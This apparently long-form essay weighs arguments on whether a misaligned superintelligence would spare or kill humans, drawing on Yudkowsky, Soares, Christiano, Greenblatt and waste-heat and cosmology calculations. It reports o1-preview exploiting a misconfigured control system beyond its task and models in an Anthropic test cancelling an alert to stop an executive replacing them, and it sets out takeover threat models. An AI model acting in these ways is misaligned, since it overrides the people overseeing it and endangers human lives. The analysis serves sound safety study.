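Programs that play board games show that an AI can be superhuman and still not take everything it could. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player, reviewed games that AlphaGo played against itself and found that the winning side often gave away points near the end. It might lead by two and a half points with twenty moves to go and then win by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The programmers had rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin, so once a win was certain, extra points did not increase its reward. A reader who raised this example in a comment on Yudkowsky's post had heard that Go programs rewarded for the margin of victory play much more aggressively.

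Yudkowsky had used the chess program Stockfish to argue the opposite. He thinks no equally simple version would play supremely well but let an opponent have a pawn or two, because a program that searches for a win will also fight for every pawn. The Go games are good evidence that this isn't true of every kind of program, and that the result depends on what the developers reward. They are much weaker evidence that people would be safe. AlphaGo's careless moves gave its opponent nothing worth having, because the opponent still lost. Similarly, an AI whose goal was fully satisfied would have no reason to seize Earth's last resources, but it would also have no reason to repair the damage it had done while pursuing that goal.

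Such an AI also might not stay easygoing. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. A satisficer has no objection to building another agent that gets the job done, and that agent might not be lazy at all. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI to take it easy would produce only a "surface patch", which would not last once the AI was clever enough to cure cancer and change itself.

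The argument about the servant shows that a satisficer might build something dangerous, but not that it would. Doing the job itself would often be good enough too, and a satisficer, by definition, could pick any acceptable option. If it tried to create a more driven mind, it would also face the same problem its makers did, which is getting that mind to reliably want the right things, and a lazy agent might well decide that this was too much trouble.

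Yudkowsky's argument from competition between companies is more persuasive. He says that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. As an example of what companies build instead, he cites a 2024 hacking exercise in which OpenAI tested its model o1-preview. The model had to retrieve hidden text from another computer, but the target had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that displayed the text. Yudkowsky thinks the persistence that makes a model good at hard problems also makes it behave like this.

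One reader replied that such tricks are normal in hacking contests, and that business customers would rather buy an AI that tells them when a goal is unachievable than one that pursues it by any means. Customers may reward some restraint, but contented AIs would keep people safe only if every superintelligence were contented or the contented ones stopped anyone from building a more ambitious kind.

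Alternatively, the AI might care mostly about the near future. Developers commonly train AIs to value later rewards less than earlier ones, which is known as discounting, and one reader said he had never seen code without it. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a reward fifty years away is worth half a percent of the same reward now. An AI that discounted this steeply would care almost nothing about distant galaxies and might never begin a Dyson shell that took a century to finish.

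Strong discounting could nevertheless be worse for people. An impatient AI would favor the resources it could get soonest, and the nearest mines and power stations are on Earth. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, delaying all its plans by a month would reduce their value by nearly 0.9 percent, about twenty million times the share it would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. A patient AI would lose very little by waiting a month for people's sake.

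The remaining possibility is an AI that respects boundaries, either because it has acquired some regard for property or because respecting property is in its interest. A critic commenting on Yudkowsky's post argued for the second. He wrote that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose a little and gain even less. An AI would similarly gain very little by killing people, he argued, since it would have to overcome their resistance and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that robs the weak. Another reader answered that once AIs produce everything and humans merely collect an income, the AIs would all gain by agreeing to cut the humans off. The critic doubted that they would agree so easily, since AIs would vary greatly in ability and the less productive ones might fear being cut off next.

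This is probably the best argument that even an indifferent AI would spare people, because it doesn't require the AI to care about them. It works only if several AIs need one another's trust and killing people has a real downside for them. A single AI with no equals and overwhelming weapons would have neither reason to hold back. Property rights would also have to cover far more than land and houses, because an AI could block Earth's sunlight with collectors orbiting the Sun without trespassing on anyone's land.

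## The view that it might spare humans because that costs so little

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human ratings, mostly agrees with Soares about what an indifferent AI would do. But he thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely have at least a very slight wish to keep people alive.

### Christiano's reply to Soares

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay, since keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion, probably by something like a month. He argues that with so little to gain, the outcome depends on whether the AI has any preference at all about human survival, which the post hardly discusses.

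A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. People spend far more than that protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. He could accept a probability as low as 50 percent that it would care a little, but not 10 percent.

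Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written with Bostrom about the future of AI, agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". He added that an AI might spare people because they were useful for trade or science, or because it didn't know how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. He also objected to Soares's tone. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so he thought it would be misleading to tell them death was nearly certain if it wasn't. He said climate activists likewise shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will kill everyone.

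Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans, and that expecting such an AI requires a further argument. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to replace actual humans with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them.

### Likelier causes of death

Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has roughly an even chance of killing billions of people. He thinks an indifferent AI might kill them incidentally, but he considers this less likely than any of three other causes.

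He thinks war between AIs is the most likely of these. A delay that barely matters to AIs as a group can be disastrous for one of them in a race. If two equal AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its rival ends up with twice as much industry as it has. The share held by the AI that paused falls from a half to a third. That loss is vastly more than a billionth, and an AI that cared slightly about humans might well refuse to accept it.

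People might also die during the takeover, especially if the AI is still fairly weak. It might threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Or killing people might be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. A stronger AI could use gentler methods.

Christiano's remaining cause of extinction is an AI whose preferences conflict with human survival. It might want Earth in particular as a giant data centre, be too impatient to wait a month, or dislike people. If the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humans, even a weak preference for or against them could decide whether they survive.

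### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the odds of these possibilities in the 2025 Redwood Research essay that gives a 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs take over. All his estimates assume such a takeover. He describes the essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Partly calculated from guesses |
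| A wish to kill people or do something equally bad to them | 4% | Guess |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | Guess |
| Total | About 25% | Rounded sum |

To estimate how often people would survive the AIs' industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so it would protect people in 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent, of takeovers, which he rounds to 70. He also gives perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which he thinks lowers the chance of failure from 20 percent to 15. That raises the protected share to about 72 percent. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly, which would raise it slightly more.

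He concludes that industry would kill a high fraction of people in about 25 percent of takeovers and everyone in 15 percent. He doesn't show how he gets from 25 to 15, so he is in effect guessing that three out of five such disasters would leave no survivors.

The chances of extinction from the three causes add up to 24 percent. Multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction from each cause (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) is slightly more accurate and gives a 22.5 percent chance of extinction, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. Greenblatt guesses that about 35 percent of people die in the 75 percent of cases without extinction. This adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so expected deaths are roughly half of everyone alive.

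The result depends most on the 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people. One reader of the essay put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With 15 percent in place of 85, and a small motive still failing a fifth of the time, people are protected in only 12 percent of takeovers. Applying the same three-in-five guess to the other 88 percent gives a 53 percent chance of extinction from industry, or about 57 percent with the other two causes included. On that reader's view, even 57 percent is probably too low, because in most of these cases the AI would have no reason to leave any survivors.

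Greenblatt has since become somewhat less optimistic. In comments on the LessWrong version of the Redwood Research essay, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 percent.

### Where a small motive might come from

Greenblatt's 85 percent combines the chance that the AI itself cares about people with the chance that others would reward it for keeping humans alive. In the comments, he gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to human survival, though in another reply he said roughly 50 percent. He was more optimistic about trade, giving a 75 percent chance that it would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs care about trade with agents they can't contact and that nobody offers more for some other outcome.

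Training is the most familiar way an AI could come to care about people. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then reward them for being considerate. A reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI shaped by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing ones alone.

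Studies of current models give this some support. In 2025, researchers led by Mantas Mazeika at the Center for AI Safety asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose consistently enough for the researchers to describe their preferences on a single scale. The models valued human lives, but they valued lives in some countries well above those in others, and some valued the wellbeing of AIs above that of certain people. Anthropic reported a more alarming result the same year, from a deliberately contrived test in which an executive who planned to replace an AI was trapped in a room without enough oxygen. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the emergency alert that could have saved him.

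These results fit Christiano's view better than they may seem to, because Anthropic's test made the model choose between a man's life and something it had a reason to want. Christiano's view requires only that the AI would save people when doing so involves almost no sacrifice. But it is hard to draw conclusions about a superintelligence from either study, since it would have options that no researcher had tested and might revise its goals after thinking about them. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay granted that language models show some kindness, but gave about a 50 percent chance that a more capable successor would end up pursuing its strongest motive at the expense of the rest. *Foom & Doom 2* goes further and predicts that, without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will be a different and more ruthless type that is not even "slightly nice".

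Even an AI with no kindness might have a motive to spare humans if it could trade with aliens. As it spread through space, it might meet a civilisation that wanted humans to survive and would offer something in return. Only a small fraction of aliens would have to care, since sparing humans would take so few resources. The reader who gave small motives a 10 to 15 percent chance thought trade was the most promising source of one, but gave actual trade and the mere prospect of it a combined chance of only 5 to 10 percent. He doubted that many aliens would mind the loss of humans in particular if they could have a trillion other happy beings instead.

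Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, where each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose that in some distant part of the universe, a civilisation has kept control of its own AI and wants to save people elsewhere. It predicts that a misaligned AI on Earth would spare humans if somebody made paperclips for it, so the civilisation makes some. The AI on Earth predicts this and spares the humans. The trade works only if each side's choice depends on what the other would do, because otherwise either could take the benefit and give nothing back.

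Christiano also thinks a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, could make an AI care very slightly about humans. An agent that accepts this idea treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents far away will choose, so it gives some weight to their values in the hope that they will do the same for its own. Soares said the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

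### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes a specific proposal based on acausal trade. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later called a version of it "anthropic capture".

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity makes a friendly superintelligence, it should run many simulations of societies about to build AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that has just taken over and hasn't yet become much smarter. If the simulated AI permanently commits to leaving people on Earth free and unharmed, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. Otherwise they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

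A misaligned AI that really has taken over Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let p be its probability that it is. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets in a simulation but loses one, Earth, in reality. It should spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The AI has to make its commitment before it is clever enough to work out where it is, so the simulators also punish attempts to find out first.

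One of Soares's objections to earlier versions concerns how often humanity succeeds. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches that are all real, and people in successful branches could give up resources to save those in failed ones. But someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success may only be unsure which outcome is already nearly inevitable. If failure is, the share of successful branches could be tiny. If success required 75 quantum coin flips to all come up heads, that share would be 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³, and the successful branches could barely secure one star for the others by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad, and he sees no reason to count branches from today instead of from two hundred years ago, when much more was still undecided.

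Soares also doubted that successful humans would know what some unknown AI wanted, or would choose to use their resources this way. The simulations deal with the first problem, since people could watch each AI and learn what it wanted before rewarding it. Matolcsi answers the second by saying he would give up some of his own share, and only a few people would need to do the same.

A more serious problem is how much the AI would give up by sparing humans. Matolcsi counts only one planet, but Christiano and Greenblatt think the delay would be the bigger loss. For an AI that wants as much matter as possible, a month's delay could put whole galaxies out of reach, and ten planets wouldn't nearly make up for them. The simulators would have to offer far more to influence that sort of AI. They could more easily influence one that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task, because it would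 have little use for extra galaxies and much to lose from being switched off.

Other simulators might reward different behaviour. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay compared the problem to Pascal's wager with several gods. Some traders might prefer a perfect frozen record of humanity to a living population that had changed over millions of years, and an AI trying to please as many traders as possible might put everybody into storage.

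### Whether caring a little is enough

Some minds might care more about the total resources they give up than about the share, even if that share is only a billionth. A critic of Greenblatt's argument pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches.

The reader who gave the 10 to 15 percent estimate offered figures that show how much this matters, though he used them for a different purpose. He imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to spare them, including the Sun. But a galaxy can have a hundred billion stars, worth 100 trillion points. If the delay needed to keep people alive made the AI lose just one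 galaxy, it would kill them, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of all those it could reach.

Greenblatt replied that this AI has a slight preference but not the kind of caring he means, which would lead an agent to spend a billionth of its wealth on people however rich it was. Humans often behave like this, he argued, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare anyone. His critics think a superintelligence would be much more likely than humans to reason that way. The argument that an AI might spare humans because doing so would take so few resources therefore depends on how the AI cares about people as well as how much, which makes it considerably less secure than it would seem from Christiano's figures.

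Soares instead objects that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it share human values completely, if the concern has to survive as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to care about the right thing. In training, "keep the humans well" and "keep the humans smiling" might produce nearly the same behaviour. But a superintelligence could find ways to keep humans smiling without keeping them well, and making the preference weaker wouldn't fix that.

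Greenblatt answers that humans respect the wishes of weaker beings to some extent, although they evolved without anyone intending that result. A critic replied that humans are a single example, and that minds formed in different conditions might not share any particular human value. That is fair, but it is also a reason not to be confident that AIs would entirely lack this respect. Developers, unlike evolution, at least try to train it into their models.

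Even an AI with the right kind of concern for humans might not act on it. Greenblatt suggests it might be impatient, racing other AIs it can't coordinate with, or simply neglectful, as human organisations often are of their smallest priorities. But he notes that impatient AIs would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans and have less reason to take over, since much of the reward would come too late.

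### Survival in a shelter, a computer or a zoo

An AI that cared very little about sparing humans would presumably do it in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, keeping people in shelters less than that, and keeping only digital copies of their minds perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to use a trillionth might scan everyone's brain and then destroy the planet.

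If an AI were willing to save people at all, he doesn't think the savings would often lead it to save only copies of them. To scan people's brains, the AI would have to gather them before its industry killed them, and it could move them into shelters with a similar delay. It might expand at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then continue. Saving Earth itself would take longer, though he guesses less than a year.

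Soares worries that an AI that wanted to save humanity might change it so much that it was no longer really what the AI had meant to protect. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but would also like to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature just as much. In another exchange with him, Christiano answered that someone trying to help a weaker creature normally stops when the creature plainly hates the help. Soares granted that this moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

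Yudkowsky and Soares call one such outcome the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, an AI keeps records of the people it has killed and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run the people as digital minds in a sort of zoo. The people in the zoo can argue about whether everyone really died. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard this as a happy ending.

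Some kinds of survival could be worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people to get something from another power that cared about them. This complicates the argument from trade, because the more that aliens or distant civilisations would give to keep humans safe, the more an AI could gain by threatening people. A commenter on his essay added that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

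### Few deaths or nearly everyone

A 2026 LessWrong reply to Greenblatt predicts a much sharper split. It gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these are not conditional on takeover, and the 63 percent includes futures in which people stay in control. According to the reply, expected deaths after a takeover would be around 89 percent. That figure follows if nearly every takeover falls into the first two groups and half of humanity dies in the second. On that reading, 29 out of 37 takeovers, or 78 percent, end in extinction or a zoo. Greenblatt's closest figure is 25 percent for extinction, which doesn't include outcomes where people are kept alive in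 a zoo.

The best argument that an AI would kill either few people or nearly everyone is that people would fight back. Anyone who saw that industry was about to boil the oceans would resist desperately. They might defeat the AI early, or the AI might exterminate them to end the threat. An AI that killed billions by accident and then let the rest live would have to care enough to avoid a massacre during its takeover but too little to avoid one afterwards. Another argument in the reply is that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

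It also compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because a superintelligence might choose how many people to kill, which a crashing plane can't do. Greenblatt points to human coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's people, and he thinks an AI could often build up power slowly without provoking a fight. Readers objected that an AI, unlike coup leaders, doesn't need a population to rule, though it might still need human allies for a while.

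### Protection through mutual benefit

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, which is how unequal species usually treat one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. Humans could wipe out many bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish that might sting them because swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating the jellyfish.

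He grants that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but argues that it would also make it easier to cooperate with them or avoid them. Humans would gladly have ants do some jobs, such as work in very small spaces, but can't explain the jobs to them. A superintelligence could talk to humans. Ability alone therefore doesn't show which option would be easiest for the AI, and he concludes that the record of other species is the best guide.

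That conclusion is premature. An AI's reason to cooperate with humans would disappear once machines did the work better, as happened with horses. Jellyfish are safe partly because people don't want to build where jellyfish live. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that humans have unintentionally harmed many rainforest species, and people would be in the same position as those species if an AI wanted Earth's land and energy.

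Mutual benefit protects people better before an AI is sure it can win. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an argument for offering AIs deals at that stage from Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, who says that a powerless agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. An AI that might lose a fight could prefer a guaranteed share of resources to a gamble on taking everything, if it believed people would keep their promise. Once it was certain of winning, people would have to rely on the AI to keep a promise it had made earlier.

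## What industrial growth would do to Earth, and what sparing Earth would cost

An AI that built too much industry on Earth would kill people, but it could avoid this by building elsewhere. School physics gives a good estimate of how much industry is too much. Estimating what the AI would lose by building elsewhere takes some cosmology and a guess about how fast machines can multiply.

### Waste heat

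Nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. A computer chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat, and even the light from a lamp warms the wall that absorbs it. Better engineering gets more work out of each joule, but the joule still becomes heat, with small exceptions such as the energy a departing spacecraft takes with it. Christiano wrote in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the by-products of rapid industrialisation matter much more than a Dyson shell. Heat is probably the hardest by-product for an AI to avoid.

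The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing as it was, the heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's in under two hundred years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) returns to his problem with current figures. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, which is an average power of 2.05 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. Direct sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre averages out at 340 over the whole globe. Earth reflects 30 percent of that and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre, or 1.21 × 10¹⁷ watts in all.

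Absorbed sunlight is therefore about 5,900 times human power use. Human power use would have to double about twelve and a half times to heat Earth as much as the Sun does, since twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192. It has doubled nearly five times since 1800, when people used about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year.

By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth warms until it radiates as much heat as it takes in. If industry adds a fraction x to the heat from sunlight, the surface temperature rises from T₀ to T₀(1 + x)^¼, where T₀ is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. After ten doublings, x is 1,024/5,900, or about 0.17, and the fourth root of 1.17 is 1.04. The absolute temperature therefore rises by 4 percent, which is a warming of about 12 °C.

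| Doublings after 2022 | Industrial heat, watts per square metre | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 7 | 5 | 2% | 1.5 °C |
| 9 | 21 | 9% | 6 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 165 | 69% | 41 °C |
| 13 | 330 | 139% | 70 °C |

Balbi and Lingam take three dangerous levels of warming from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. Industry would reach these levels after nine, ten and just over twelve doublings.

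Some people could survive warming of 12 °C by living near the poles or in cooled buildings, if they still had food and power. But two more doublings would raise Earth's average surface temperature to about 55 °C, so if growth continued, extinction would follow mass death after only about two doublings.

The formula treats the whole planet as a single point and leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that earlier climate simulations had assumed for the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 °C of warming, against 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations, so its estimates may be somewhat too low. Because growth is exponential, even large errors wouldn't much change when Earth reaches each danger level. If only a tenth of the energy became heat, Earth would reach each level after 3.3 more doublings of energy use.

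How soon this would happen depends on how fast the industry grows. Human energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year in the industrial era. At that rate, ten doublings take about 350 years. Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation growing at 1 percent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, unless it stopped growing or moved its industry into space. Machines that doubled their industry every year would complete ten doublings in a decade. The warming would lag behind the growth, because the top hundred metres of the ocean would take about three years to do most of its warming, by a rough calculation. An industry that doubled every month could therefore pass every level in the table before people felt most of the heat.

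### Where the power would come from

Fossil fuels could not power ten doublings. According to *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness"*, coal, oil and gas together hold about 940 billion tonnes of carbon. At roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, burning them all would release 3.8 × 10²² joules, enough for about three weeks at the tenth doubling.

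Solar panels on the ground heat the planet much less than other energy sources, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat only by reflecting less than the ground they cover. Even perfectly black panels over the entire planet would warm it by about 27 °C. But sunlight reaching the ground averages 185 watts per square metre, so panels with 20 percent efficiency would cover nearly all of Earth's land at the eighth doubling. People would starve for lack of farmland before they overheated.

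The table therefore best describes an industry that runs on nuclear power or on energy from collectors in space. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could offset the heat for a while by shading Earth. It would have to block about 17 percent of sunlight at the tenth doubling and all of it by twelve and a half doublings.

### Living things as fuel

Burning the entire biosphere, which Soares claims an AI could do for energy, would release about as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days. According to *The Woody Planet*, all living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* doubles the carbon in plants to estimate their dry weight. Doing the same for all living things gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Dry wood releases about 20 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so the biosphere holds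 roughly 2.2 × 10²² joules.

That is far short of the ten days that Soares recalled for a square metre of ground. But most living matter is on land, which covers 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres. If all of it were on land, each square metre there would hold about 148 megajoules. An average day brings 16 megajoules of sunlight to the ground, so this is about nine days' worth, which roughly matches Soares's figure if he meant land. In forests, which hold nearly 80 percent of the world's biomass, the figure is closer to thirty days.

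Burning every living thing on Earth would supply as much energy as humans now use in 34 years, which could matter to an AI that was short of power just after a takeover. Even then, fossil fuels would be a better choice, since they contain about 1.7 times as much carbon in far more concentrated deposits. By the tenth doubling, burning all of Earth's living things would power the industry for only twelve days.

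### How soon growth could move off Earth

Industrial growth would probably begin on Earth, where the factories are. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, contains the best-known calculation of how fast growth could continue elsewhere. It describes how a civilisation could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson shell.

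They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and make five assumptions about efficiency and speed:

- The system turns a third of the sunlight it collects into usable power.
- The only power at the start comes from that first square kilometre.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet.
- Processing the material into new collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
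- Half of Mercury is suitable material.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors. A tenth of that power launches 33 kilograms a second, at 9 megajoules per kilogram. Over five years that is about five million tonnes, enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors at the weight Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The new collectors then power much more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

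In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong called dismantling a planet the conservative assumption, because the more daring alternative is to invent materials so good that nobody needs to. Full automation is a much less conservative assumption, since machines would have to mine, refine, build and repair everything on Mercury without people, and nobody has come close to that. The six hours in the title of *Eternity in six hours* is how long the finished shell would need to collect the energy for launching probes to every galaxy they could reach, and doesn't include construction. That figure assumes fusion-powered probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. With 500-ton machines, it rises to about 11,400 years.

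If the assumptions about Mercury hold, an AI would not need to ruin Earth to get more power. By a rough calculation, its collectors would supply more power within twenty years than Earth's industry would use after ten doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost, which suggests an AI might need few or no doublings on Earth before it left. But an AI whose industry on Earth doubled every year would reach the tenth doubling well before Mercury's collectors overtook it. Unless it had a reason to stop growing here, it could make the planet deadly while the shell of collectors was still small.

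The shell itself would also be deadly. Soares expects it to freeze Earth, which would happen if the AI stored the Sun's energy or sent it away with its probes. If the AI instead used the energy in the shell, the energy would become heat, and the shell would eventually radiate as much total power as the Sun does now, mostly as infrared. Earth might then stay warm but dark, and because crops can't grow on infrared, people would need artificial light to grow food.

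### What a delay would cost

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how quickly the accelerating expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach. Light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies are within that distance.

The distance shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost in a year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. He finds much the same share for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light.

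The AI would therefore lose about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach, or one part in 60 billion, by waiting one month. That is well inside Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth and fits the Redwood Research estimate of well below a billionth. The AI would lose a trillionth by waiting less than two days, a fifth of a billionth by waiting a year, and a billionth by waiting five years.

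The AI would also waste starlight while it waited. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of its output is again about one part in five billion of what remains, which roughly doubles the total loss. Leaving a gap in the shell for Earth would add almost nothing, since it affects only one star.

These figures depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), there is a limit to which galaxies can be reached only if the expansion accelerates. Like Ord, it places that limit at galaxies whose light has been stretched by the expansion to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. Ord warns that the standard model of cosmology is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, fewer galaxies would move out of reach, so even less would be lost by waiting.

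The guess that sparing Earth would delay an AI by about a month is less certain than the cosmology, but a simple comparison gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Suppose a considerate AI stops expanding its industry on Earth after seven doublings, when waste heat would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 °C, and a ruthless one continues to thirteen. The ruthless AI then has 64 times as much industry on Earth and can perhaps send 64 times as much equipment into space. But equipment can also multiply in space, so the considerate AI needs at most six extra doublings there to catch up.

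If machines in space double every five days, six doublings take a month. If they double every ten months, six doublings take five years, and the AI loses about a billionth of the resources it could otherwise reach. Even at the speed of human industry, which doubles every 35 years, the delay would be 210 years and the loss about one part in 24 million. An AI that kept Earth's industry at its 2022 level would have to make up thirteen doublings instead of six, which would roughly double each delay and loss.

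Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the harm, since unchecked growth on Earth would become deadly after about ten doublings and probably leave nobody alive after two or three more. Christiano and Greenblatt are right that a patient AI with no rivals could avoid this by giving up a tiny share of what it could reach. But a one-month delay would still lose it a quarter of a galaxy on average, or perhaps 25 billion stars, and an AI willing to give up only eight million stars for humanity would kill everyone to avoid it.

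### Impatience and rivals

The galaxies an AI would lose by waiting matter so little that almost any impatience outweighs them. If an AI values each year's rewards even one part in a billion less than the previous year's, the delay itself matters more to it than the lost galaxies. The table shows how much an AI would lose by delaying its plans in different situations. The entry for the AI with a rival is based on two equal AIs that double their industry every year. Only one of them pauses, and they finally divide everything in proportion to their industry.

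| Situation | Loss from one month | Loss from one year |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, no rivals | 0.0000000017% | 0.00000002% |
| Discounts by 0.1% a year | 0.008% | 0.1% |
| Discounts by 1% a year | 0.08% | 1% |
| Patient, with one equal rival | 3% of its share | 33% of its share |

An AI that discounts by just 0.1 percent a year therefore loses about five million times as much from a month's delay as a patient one does. It might still spare people if it cared about them moderately, but a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources for them would no longer be enough.

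An AI that spares Earth gives up far more if it has a rival and the two can't agree on a limit. Suppose one stops after seven doublings on Earth while the other continues to thirteen, and both then expand into space at the same rate. The AI that stopped early ends up with one unit of industry for every 64 its rival has, so its share falls from a half to 1/65, or about 1.5 percent. Faster machines shorten the delay but don't change this share, because the rival still gets six doublings ahead.

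If both AIs stopped at seven doublings, they would keep equal shares and lose only the tiny amount that a single AI would. Each could check that the other was keeping to the limit, because an industry large enough to overheat Earth would be easy to see with an infrared telescope. They would still need a way to punish cheating before the cheat got far ahead.

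## The view that humans cannot foresee how they would be killed

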